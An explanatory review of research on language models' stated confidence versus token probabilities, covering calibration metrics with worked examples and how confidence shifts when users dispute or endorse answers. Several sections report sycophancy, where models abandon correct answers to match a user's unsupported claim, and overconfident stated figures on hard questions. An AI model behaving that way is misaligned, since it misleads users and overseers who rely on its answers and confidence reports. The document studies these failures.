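# Stated confidence and internal probability when language models are challenged or agreed with

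## The signals, the kinds of pressure and the scores

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a chat assistant composes its replies by drawing on those probabilities. There are two main ways to estimate how sure the assistant is of an answer. The first is to ask it how likely the answer is to be correct. The number or phrase it gives is its stated confidence, which papers also call verbal or verbalized confidence. The second is to look at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of the answer, which people often describe as its internal probability.

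Stated confidence and internal probability may each stop being informative after a user argues, insists or agrees. Much of the direct evidence comes from short factual questions put to downloadable (open-weight) models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It may not apply to the largest commercial systems or to long answers.

Suppose a user asks which planet the moon Triton orbits, and a model correctly answers "Neptune". The user replies, "I think that's wrong, it's Uranus." Before that reply, an observer could estimate the model's confidence in several ways. They could ask the model for a confidence figure, compute the probability of the token "Neptune", ask the model whether "Neptune" is true and read off the probability of "true", ask the original question ten times and count how often the model answers "Neptune", or feed the model's internal activity into a small classifier. After the reply,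 the observer could use the same methods again, but would have to choose whether to rate "Neptune" or the model's current answer. "The model lost confidence" could mean a drop in any of these estimates. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) treats confidence as something that can't be observed directly, so every signal is a proxy for it.

### How to take each reading

Researchers can obtain a model's stated confidence with a prompt alone, but the prompts vary. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared one-stage prompts, where the model gives an answer and its probability in the same reply, with two-stage prompts, where it answers first and rates the answer in a second round. Some of their prompts asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess rated most likely. Others asked for a phrase such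 as "Likely", which the researchers converted to a number using either a survey of 123 people or how often answers given with that phrase were correct on a separate set of questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead includes the scale in the prompt, with ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range. In every format, the model generates the report as text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that this text is sampled from several figures the model could have given, so a single report depends partly on chance.

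Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of an answer, given everything before it in the conversation. It is simplest when the answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For each token the model computes a raw score, called a logit. Taking the logits x of the option letters, the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

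pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, an option that leads its only rival by 4 logits gets a probability of 0.98. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so at T = 3.3 the same lead gives 0.77. In temperature scaling, researchers choose the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends it as the simplest and often the most effective remedy for miscalibration. Because temperature scaling has a single parameter, it changes the model's confidence without changing which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

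The value 3.3 comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), in which Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues fitted it for Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, on two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They fitted it on first answers, before the model saw any advice, and then used it throughout. Their second-turn figures therefore assume that the correction still holds after the model has read the advice.

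Longer answers need a way of combining tokens. Multiplying the probabilities penalises length, so the usual measure is sequence likelihood, the exponential of the mean log-probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, use this form, where n is the number of tokens:

c = exp( (1/n) Σₜ log p(wₜ | all earlier tokens) )

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their sequence likelihood is the cube root of that, 0.71. A researcher with access to token probabilities can compute the sequence likelihood of any string, including an answer the model never gave, by placing it after the conversation. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that some vendors, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, return the logarithms of these probabilities through a programming interface, but others do not.

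P(True) is the probability a model gives to the verdict that a proposed answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured it by showing a model a question and a proposed answer, offering the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reading the probability of "(A)". This is still a token probability, but unlike the probability of one particular wording, it does not fall merely because the answer has several equally good wordings.

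Agreement among repeated samples can measure confidence even when a company hides the token probabilities. Tian and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, used another model to judge which ones meant the same thing, and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If nine of the ten answers are "Neptune", the confidence is 0.9. The measure depends on the sampling settings. If a researcher always takes the most likely token, the ten answers to each question are identical, so the agreement is always 1.0 and gives no information about the model's confidence.

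The last signal bypasses the output. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a model holds at a given layer and token while it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from such vectors. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, averages the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of the answer, standardises the result to get a vector h, and fits a weight vector v so that

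s = σ(v · h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

predicts whether the model's first answer was correct. Tran then freezes v and applies it to later turns. Freezing keeps the instrument the same before and after the user speaks. It cannot guarantee that a pattern which marked correct answers at the first turn still marks them at the second.

### What an internal probability is a probability of

Calling a number "internal" describes where it comes from but does not establish that it is a degree of belief. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes the probability of the next token, the probability of a complete phrase, and a probability that the model prints as text, which the paper classes as a separate channel.

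Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that the first two signals should not match the chance of being right, even in an ideal model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that has learned to predict the next toss as accurately as possible should always answer "heads", so its probability of producing "heads" should be 1. The same model should say 60% when asked for the chance of heads, and both answers are correct. On this view, researchers make a category error when they call a model overconfident because its generation probabilities exceed its accuracy. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model report its probabilities in words or figures.

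The argument about what token probabilities mean is a good one, but it does not show that they are useless as predictors. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models' probabilities over lettered options matched accuracy well across many multiple-choice tasks. Wagner and Abend also concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. A token probability can help sort right answers from wrong ones even if it is not a belief. Researchers need to measure how much it helps, both before and after the user pushes back.

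*Are language models rational?* (2024) also points out that a model's probabilities concern the next token, whereas a degree of belief concerns a proposition. Keeling and Street try several rules for deriving a degree of belief from token probabilities. Using only the probability of "Yes" ignores "sure" and "absolutely". Adding these up still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one figure. Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also shift the probabilities.

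Answer probability is conditional on all the preceding text, including the user's messages, so pushback can change it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured how much the preceding text can affect this probability even when nobody disputes anything. The study took answers from five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets and recomputed each answer's sequence likelihood in different contexts, keeping the answer, and therefore its correctness, fixed. The average likelihood was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

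When a user writes "it's Uranus" and the probability of "Uranus" jumps, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may have revised something like an estimate of which planet is right, or the word may have become an easier continuation because it now appears in the conversation. Both could be true, and the jump alone is not enough to tell them apart. Stated confidence is also ambiguous, since there is evidence that it is a better guide to whether a model will commit to an answer than to whether the answer is correct. Given these ambiguities, it is not very surprising that Tran found the signals moving in different directions on a single transcript.

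### Confidence in which answer?

Much confusion in this literature comes from a simpler source. Suppose the model's probabilities before and after the challenge are these (the numbers are invented):

| | Neptune | Uranus | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After the challenge | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The model has flipped, meaning that its answer changed from one turn to a later one. First-answer confidence, its confidence in the answer it gave before the pressure, has fallen from 0.70 to 0.08. Current-answer confidence, its confidence in whatever it answers now, has risen from 0.70 to 0.90. Researchers could therefore read the table correctly and report either that criticism sharply lowers the model's confidence or that criticism makes the model more confident, depending on which measure they use.

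Published studies differ in which answer's confidence they measure. Kumaran and colleagues follow the option the model chose first, even if the model later switches. Zhang and colleagues score the response given at each turn. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, they found that among conversations where confidence rose after a persuasive message, an average of 23.7% had gone from a correct answer to an incorrect one. These cases are like the one in the table, and a study that tracks confidence in the first answer would normally record them as falls in confidence.

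The wording of a request for stated confidence determines whether the model rates its old answer or its new one, sometimes without the observer intending it. After the model changes its answer, "How sure are you?" most naturally refers to the new one, so an observer who wants to measure confidence in the old answer has to name it. The two measures are the same when the model keeps its answer. An average over all conversations therefore mixes cases where the choice of measure makes no difference with cases where it changes whether confidence appears to rise or fall.

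### The kinds of pressure

The user's message in the Triton exchange does two things at once. It disputes the answer and it names another. Experiments separate these ingredients and add others:

| Kind of message | Example, after the answer "Neptune" | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty challenge | "I think that's wrong." | Dispute, with no alternative |
| Supplied answer | "It's Uranus." | A specific answer, right or wrong |
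| Claimed expertise | "I'm an astronomer, and it's Uranus." | A reason to trust the source |
| Unanimous peers | "Four other models all said Uranus." | Apparent agreement among sources |
| Agreement | "Yes, that's correct." | Endorsement, with no new answer |

Tran tests messages that supply an answer, either correct or plausible but wrong, with and without an accusation of error. Tran also includes a plain request to answer again as a control, because any second turn might cause a change that would otherwise look like a response to being challenged. Kumaran and colleagues use a similar baseline, in which the message mentions another model but blanks out its answer.

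A prompt can convey a source's expertise with a title or a stated accuracy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attributed the same wrong answer to the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work and several independent sources that agreed. In a separate test, they stated how often the source had been right before. Kumaran and colleagues attributed advice to a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Researchers can use a stated accuracy to calculate how much weight the advice should carry, which they can't do with a claim such as "I'm an expert".

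A paper's description of the pressure it tests does not always match the message the model receives. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines pressure as disagreement without new information and illustrates it with an empty challenge: "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" But the message in its main pressure condition names a wrong answer and then asks whether the model is sure. That message is a supplied answer, so results from it may not hold for an empty challenge.

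### Sycophancy, and when a change of answer is right

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's view even when the view is wrong. Shapira and colleagues define factual sycophancy more narrowly, as endorsing a claim the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. For example, a model might say that Triton orbits Neptune, then switch to Uranus when the user disagrees but offers no new information.

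A model can be right to change its answer. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of Violin Concerto No. 1, then switches to Max Bruch after the user supplies a reference note about Bruch's concerto of that name. Ma and colleagues call this rational updating and contrast it with unsupported yielding, where the model drops a correct answer although the user has offered no new information.

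The two papers implicitly disagree on how to tell the cases apart. Ma and colleagues use outcomes, counting correct answers that turn wrong under pressure and wrong answers that turn correct given evidence. Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the support available at the time, since the model has no access to the answer key. This second standard is better in principle, because a model that corrects a wrong answer only because a user asserted the right one has still given way without good reason, and is right by luck. But most experiments report outcomes because they are much easier to measure than justification.

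A low flip rate can also be misleading. Shapira and colleagues compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions. The models had at first got half of these wrong, and for that half the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%, which makes Opus 5 look far less sycophantic. But when the same suggestions came from sources presented as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%, so some of what looks like resistance to flattery may be resistance to suggestions from any source. Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would, which suggests that seeking the user's approval isn't the whole explanation.

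### Scoring a signal

A signal is useful if it helps someone tell right answers from wrong ones, which it can do through calibration or discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The two can differ widely, as the following ten invented answers show.

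| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.97 | yes | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.92 | yes | 0.0064 |
| 5 | 0.88 | no | 0.7744 |
| 6 | 0.86 | yes | 0.0196 |
| 7 | 0.84 | no | 0.7056 |
| 8 | 0.82 | no | 0.6724 |
| 9 | 0.76 | no | 0.5776 |
| 10 | 0.72 | no | 0.5184 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. With bins a tenth wide, the top bin holds four answers with an average confidence of 0.955 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.045. The next holds four answers with an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.25, a gap of 0.60. The last holds two answers with an average confidence of 0.74, both wrong, a gap of 0.74. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.045 + 0.4 × 0.60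 + 0.2 × 0.74, or about 0.41, which is very poor.

The figure depends on how the answers are binned. Zhang and colleagues use bins of equal width, as above, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin. With two bins of five answers each, the figure for this table would fall to 0.37.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column of the table adds up to 3.28, so the Brier score is 0.33. Improving either calibration or discrimination lowers the score, so lower is better.

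The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except answer 6 against answer 5, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

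So this signal ranks answers almost perfectly but is badly calibrated. If every confidence in the table were 0.5, the ECE would be zero because half the answers are correct, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5 because the signal would no longer distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues mention this case as a warning about relying on ECE. The constant signal also has the better Brier score, 0.25 against 0.33, but it is no use to someone who has time to check only five of the ten answers. With the original signal, checking the five least confident answers would catch four of the five errors. A rule that lowered the original scores without changing their order could fix the calibration and leave the AUROC at 0.96, but no such rule could make the constant signal distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

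Pushback makes ECE harder to interpret because ECE compares confidence with accuracy, and pressure changes accuracy. If every answer carries a confidence of 0.8 and accuracy falls from 80% to 50% because users have talked the model out of correct answers, ECE rises from 0 to 0.3 even though confidence has not changed. Zhang and colleagues compute ECE separately at each turn, which shows that calibration gets worse but does not by itself show whether a change in confidence or in accuracy caused it.

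The second trap is pairing a confidence score with the correctness label for a different answer. Kim and Kang insist that both must refer to the same answer. After the Triton flip, the model's confidence in Neptune is 0.08, and its current answer, Uranus, is wrong. An analyst who pairs the 0.08 with that error will count it as well-placed doubt about a wrong answer, when it is actually low confidence in the right one.

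## What ordinary calibration tests say about each way of eliciting confidence

Researchers began comparing these signals in 2022, using single-turn questions where nobody disputed or endorsed the answer. Their results are the baseline for judging what pushback does, but they conflict. Some papers found that stated confidence was the better guide to accuracy, while others found that token probabilities or agreement among samples was better. The papers tested different models and also used different measurements, and the choice of measurement strongly affects the results.

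### The early comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues published their work on P(True) in 2022. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, published the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to write its confidence next to its answers to maths problems. They compared this written confidence with the token probabilities the model assigned to the answer itself and to the word "True" after the answer.

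Tian and colleagues turned to chat models in 2023, testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 1 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat. They concluded that stated confidence is typically better calibrated than the models' "conditional probabilities". That sounds like a claim about token probabilities, but most of the models didn't expose any, so the researchers used agreement among ten samples instead. These are their results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with one guess per question:

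| Model | ECE, ten samples | ECE, stated | Ranking, ten samples | Ranking, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

The ranking columns show the accuracy of the answers that remain as the least confident are discarded, averaged over every cut-off, so higher is better. Stated confidence has the lower ECE for all five models but the worse ranking score for three of them. Some of the difference in ranking scores may arise because the sampling method returns the most common of ten answers, which could be right more often than a single guess.

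Tian and colleagues also found that asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, usually improved calibration. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-3.5's ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. Having the model reason step by step before rating its answer did not help.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that models overstate their confidence, especially on harder tasks, and that agreement among five samples consistently outperformed stated confidence. Tian and colleagues ranked the two signals in the opposite order, but the studies collected their samples differently. Xiong and colleagues used a prompt that also asked for a confidence figure, whereas Tian and colleagues appear to have used the question alone, according to Kim and Kang's review of twelve such studies.

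### What preference training does to token probabilities

Tian and colleagues had reason to distrust chat models' probabilities because of how these models are trained. A language model first learns to predict text, and the best strategy at that stage is to match frequencies. If 70% of relevant texts continue with one answer, the model should give that answer a probability of 0.7. Developers then often train the model on human preferences, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training rewards replies that people rate highly, so matching frequencies is no longer the best strategy.

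Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model's best guess has a 70% chance of being right while the only alternative has a 30% chance. Always giving the best guess earns 0.7 on average. Choosing between the two in proportion to their chances earns 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving its best guess towards 1, even though that guess still has a 70% chance of being right. This resembles Wagner and Abend's coin, where the ideal predictor always answers "heads".

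Tian and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model before and after RLHF and found that the training had generally worsened both the calibration of its log-probabilities and how well they ranked answers. Temperature scaling, the obvious remedy for exaggerated probabilities, reduced the ECE of GPT-3.5's sampled probabilities on SciQ only from 0.256 to 0.180, but reduced the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.234 to 0.084.

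The Llama comparison covers only one model from 2023, and post-training has changed a lot since. The comparison explains why researchers started using stated confidence, but the effect could be quite a bit larger or smaller in current systems.

### Why the comparisons disagree

"Token probability" can refer to many different numbers for the same answer. Kim and Kang's method of rescoring a fixed answer in different contexts also shows how much the context affects the comparison with stated confidence. The model wrote a short answer after "Guess:" and a number between 0 and 1 after "Probability:". Kim and Kang then scored the answer's tokens in three positions: at the start of a reply to the plain question, after "Answer:", and after "Guess:" in the original confidence prompt. The stated confidence stayed the same, so any change in the comparison came from the token score.

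With Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the choice of position reversed the result on both measures:

| Where the answer's tokens are scored | Better calibrated (ECE) | Better at ranking (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| After the plain question | Stated confidence, by 0.194 | Stated confidence, by 0.280 |
| After "Answer:" | Stated confidence, by 0.170 | Stated confidence, by 0.283 |
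| After "Guess:" | Token score, by 0.087 | Token score, by 0.060 |

A researcher who used only the first row would recommend asking the model for its confidence, while one who used only the last would recommend reading its token probabilities, even though both rows describe the same 1,000 answers.

Kim and Kang ran this comparison on three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) and four question sets, twelve settings in all. Moving from the plain question to the "Guess:" position changed which signal ranked answers better in nine settings and which was better calibrated in four. The average AUROC of the token score rose from 0.604 to 0.762, compared with 0.698 for stated confidence. AUROC depends only on order, so the prompt can't simply have inflated every probability by the same rule. It changed the order of the answers, so temperature scaling could not reconcile the two sets of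 scores.

The high score after "Guess:" calls for some caution. Kim and Kang took a second answer to each question, written under a prompt that didn't mention confidence, and scored both answers in both positions. The two did equally well on average after the plain question, but after "Guess:" the answer the model had originally written there scored 0.216 higher. So the token score in that position partly reflects where the answer came from, and an answer supplied by someone else would not get the same boost.

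The other choices had smaller effects in the same twelve settings:

| Choice | Average shift in the ECE comparison | Better-calibrated signal changes | Better-ranking signal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question or "Guess:" position | 0.254 | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Model's own answer or the reference answer | 0.077 | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All the answer's tokens or only the first | 0.052 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

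After the plain question, replacing ten-bin ECE with other calibration formulas shifted the comparison by at most 0.026 on average and never changed which measure was better calibrated. The choice of formula therefore matters less here than the context in which researchers obtained the probability, which papers often leave out. Kim and Kang's review covers fifteen comparisons from the twelve studies, and eleven state this context. Six of the eleven used a prompt that asked only for an answer, and five used one that asked for confidence.

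On multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, measured confidence also depends on whether the probabilities are normalised over the valid options. Suppose a model gives 0.06 to "A", 0.02 to "B" and nearly all the rest to words such as "The". Its raw confidence in "A" is 0.06, but its normalised confidence is 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed ECE both ways for five small models and found an average difference of 0.149. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B, whose ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones.

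Context still matters after the scores are recalibrated. In a later round with five models and 20 settings, Kim and Kang learned a mapping from token score to accuracy in one context and applied it to the same answers in another. In every setting, the Brier score was worse than with a mapping learned in the context where it was applied. With their more flexible mapping, the score was worse by 0.12 to 0.15 on average, a large difference given that the matching mapping scored between 0.17 and 0.20. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise found that a method can be well calibrated, or rank answers well, and still be sensitive to changes in the prompt. A user's objection is also a change in the prompt, so a good score before the objection is weak evidence about the score after it.

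Kim and Kang found the same reversal, on average, in larger Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Both signals still ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, so Kim and Kang don't conclude that either is useless.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

In Kim and Kang's twelve settings, stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.426, worse than the token score in any position. Stated confidence had been far better calibrated in the larger chat models that Tian and colleagues tested. Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit suggests that question difficulty partly explains the difference.

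They put five question sets to each model, wording the prompt in five ways and using 500 questions for each combination. To get token confidence, they had the model produce a single token and read the probabilities of the valid options. They asked for a confidence figure in a follow-up message. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token confidence | ECE, stated confidence |
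|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same questions. The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B, whose token probabilities were spread across the options and roughly matched its low accuracy, while its stated confidence implied that it was right most of the time. All five models were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

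On the four easier sets, which covered film-review sentiment, news topics, inference between sentences and school science, the difference between the two ECEs was usually near zero, negative or mixed. So the audit shows that small models overstated their confidence where they knew least, which is where an overseer would most want a warning, but not that they always do so.

A model may also fail to give a usable figure. With one wording of the prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies about film reviews, though the model usually complied with other wordings. An average that leaves out unreadable replies can look reasonable while covering only a selected part of the data, so they excluded any combination where fewer than 80% of replies contained a readable number.

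### A few round numbers

Even when models give readable figures, they use few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on SST-2, the film-review set, and that over half of its reports were exactly 95%. They saw the same pattern on four datasets and with a second model. Kim and Kang's prompt allowed any value from 0 to 1, but 98% of the replies were multiples of 0.05.

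Clustering makes stated confidence less useful for deciding which answers to review. If half of all answers carry 95%, an overseer who has time to review a fifth of them can't use confidence to choose within that half. Clustering also distorts evaluations. Merdjanovska and colleagues scored methods by rejecting the least confident answers and measuring accuracy on the rest. Where many answers tie, the curve has gaps that the analyst must fill. A straight line across a gap includes cut-offs that no threshold could produce, which a step avoids. Agreement among samples, which also yields few distinct values, ranked best or worst depending on this choice. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps.

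Their remedy for the clustering is to use the probabilities of the digits as well as the digits the model printed. At each position, they take the average of the possible digits, weighted by their token probabilities. For a two-digit percentage, with p₁ and p₂ the probabilities at the first and second positions, this amounts to

c = ( 10 · Σ d · p₁(d) + Σ d · p₂(d) ) / 100,

where d runs over the digits 0 to 9.

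In an invented example, a model prints "95" as its confidence for two questions. For the first question, the first digit has probabilities of 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 7, which average to 8.6. The second digit has probabilities of 0.8 for 5, 0.1 for 8 and 0.1 for 0, which average to 4.8. The weighted confidence is (86 + 4.8) / 100, or 0.908. For the second question, the first digit has probabilities of 0.95 for 9 and 0.05 for 8, which average to 8.95. The second digit has the same probabilities as before, so the weighted confidence is 0.943. The second question now ranks higher, although the model printed 95 for both.

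Weighting the digits of a stated confidence by their token probabilities requires access to those probabilities but no extra calls to the model, and it reduces the role of chance that Keeling and Street noted in any single sampled report. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured gains over the plain figures of 2.3 points in the area under the rejection curve and 0.9 points in AUROC. Compared with the token probability of the answer itself, the gains were 1.3 and 4.7 points. The modest improvement over the plain figures comes from ordering answers that used to tie. If a model puts nearly all its probability on "95" whether it is right or wrong, weighting the digits won't help.

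### Rating the alternatives as well

A high rating for one answer means less if the model would rate competing answers just as highly. Kim and Kang tested this by placing different answers after "Guess:" and having the model supply only the probability. The ratings were far better at screening out nonsense than at separating correct answers from plausible mistakes. Across their 20 settings, answers of the wrong kind, taken from unrelated questions, got an average probability of 0.18. But on matched questions, the reference answer scored only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer. On TriviaQA, when the reference was replaced with another accepted wording of the same answer, the wrong answer scored 0.019 higher.

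Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, attribute some of this to suggestibility, meaning that a model becomes more confident in a claim because someone has presented it. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They note that this need not be irrational, since someone raising a claim could be slight evidence for it. They also compare this to sycophancy, where a model may accept a user's claim because it has no grounds to refute it.

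If suggestibility is worse for unfamiliar subjects, the total confidence across competing answers should be higher on questions the model gets wrong. If the model instead recognises its own ignorance, the total should be near 1 when it is right and near 0 when it is wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin checked this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, using P(True) as the rating. Many of the wrong answers had totals near 0, but others had very high totals, and both the mean and the median were higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

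The result fits their hypothesis but doesn't quite prove it, because accuracy is only a rough proxy for a model's knowledge. The model also generated the competing answers itself, and the ones for unfamiliar questions may be more plausible than the ones for familiar questions. Either way, the individual ratings are too high, because they add up to more than 1 for answers that can't all be true.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use that total to correct the rating, in a method they call DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence). The model answers the question, then generates alternatives, or distractors. Where token probabilities are available, a beam search finds distinct answers to which the model assigns high probability. Otherwise the model lists candidates when prompted. It then rates its answer and each alternative in separate prompts, because a model that sees all the candidates together can make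 its ratings add up to 1 by arithmetic, hiding the inconsistency the method is meant to detect.

Some alternatives will overlap. A second, smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, assigns each alternative a weight w. The weight is low if the alternative repeats another one or is compatible with the main answer. With f₀ as the rating of the main answer and fᵢ as the rating of alternative i, the normalised confidence is

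f₀ / β, where β = max( 1, f₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ ).

Suppose the model rates "Neptune" at 0.9 as the planet that Triton orbits, but also rates "Uranus" at 0.5 and "Saturn" at 0.4, each with a weight of 1. The ratings sum to 1.8, so β is 1.8 and the confidence in "Neptune" drops to 0.9 / 1.8, or 0.5. If the two rivals were rated 0.05 and 0.03 instead, the sum would be 0.98, β would be 1 and the confidence would stay at 0.9. The last step averages the resulting confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with it. If four of five sampled answers were "Neptune", the final confidence in the first case would be (0.5 + 0.8) / 2, or 0.65.

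Dividing by β assumes that suggestibility inflates every competing answer by the same factor, and that the model's underlying confidences would otherwise add up to 1. Nobody can check those assumptions directly, but the method can still be useful if it predicts accuracy. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, P(True) alone had an ECE of 0.240 and an AUROC of 0.817. Normalising changed these to 0.171 and 0.853, and averaging with sample agreement gave 0.097 and 0.879. Sample agreement alone did not match these results even with 100 samples. The overlap weights were essential, because without them the normalised ratings had an ECE of 0.358, worse than the unnormalised ratings.

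DINCO also gave almost every question a distinct confidence score. With plain P(True), about a third of all pairs of questions had identical scores, and even the strictest threshold that accepted any answers accepted 24% of the wrong ones.

The advantage is less clear on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, where Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DINCO had an ECE of 0.089, against 0.547 for P(True) and 0.263 for the probability of the generated answer. But the answer's probability was slightly better at separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.800 against DINCO's 0.786. When the researchers used only what an outsider can see, replacing token probabilities with stated percentages, DINCO's AUROC fell to 0.605. Plain agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.750, although its ECE was worse, at 0.220 against DINCO's 0.161.

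## How a model produces a stated confidence and what that number tracks

A model usually states its confidence after it has given its answer. It could assess the question and its answer only when asked for a rating, or it could form an assessment while processing the answer and retrieve it when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call the first possibility just-in-time computation and the second cached retrieval. The distinction matters for pushback because a cached assessment would exist before the user objected.

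### Looking for a cached value

At every layer of a model, a token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, but never on later ones. The main experiment uses this restriction. Its prompt gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten confidence phrases, and finally "Confidence:". Nothing before the line break mentions confidence, so if the hidden state at the line break controls the rating, the model must have prepared the rating before any request for one.

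The first test was steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a hidden state and observing how the output changes. Kumaran and colleagues took the average hidden state for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". They used only correct answers, so that the vector would not simply reflect whether an answer was correct. Adding this vector at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon, where the model generates the rating, also changed the rating, but at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect one token after the line break or at the colon just before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first token.

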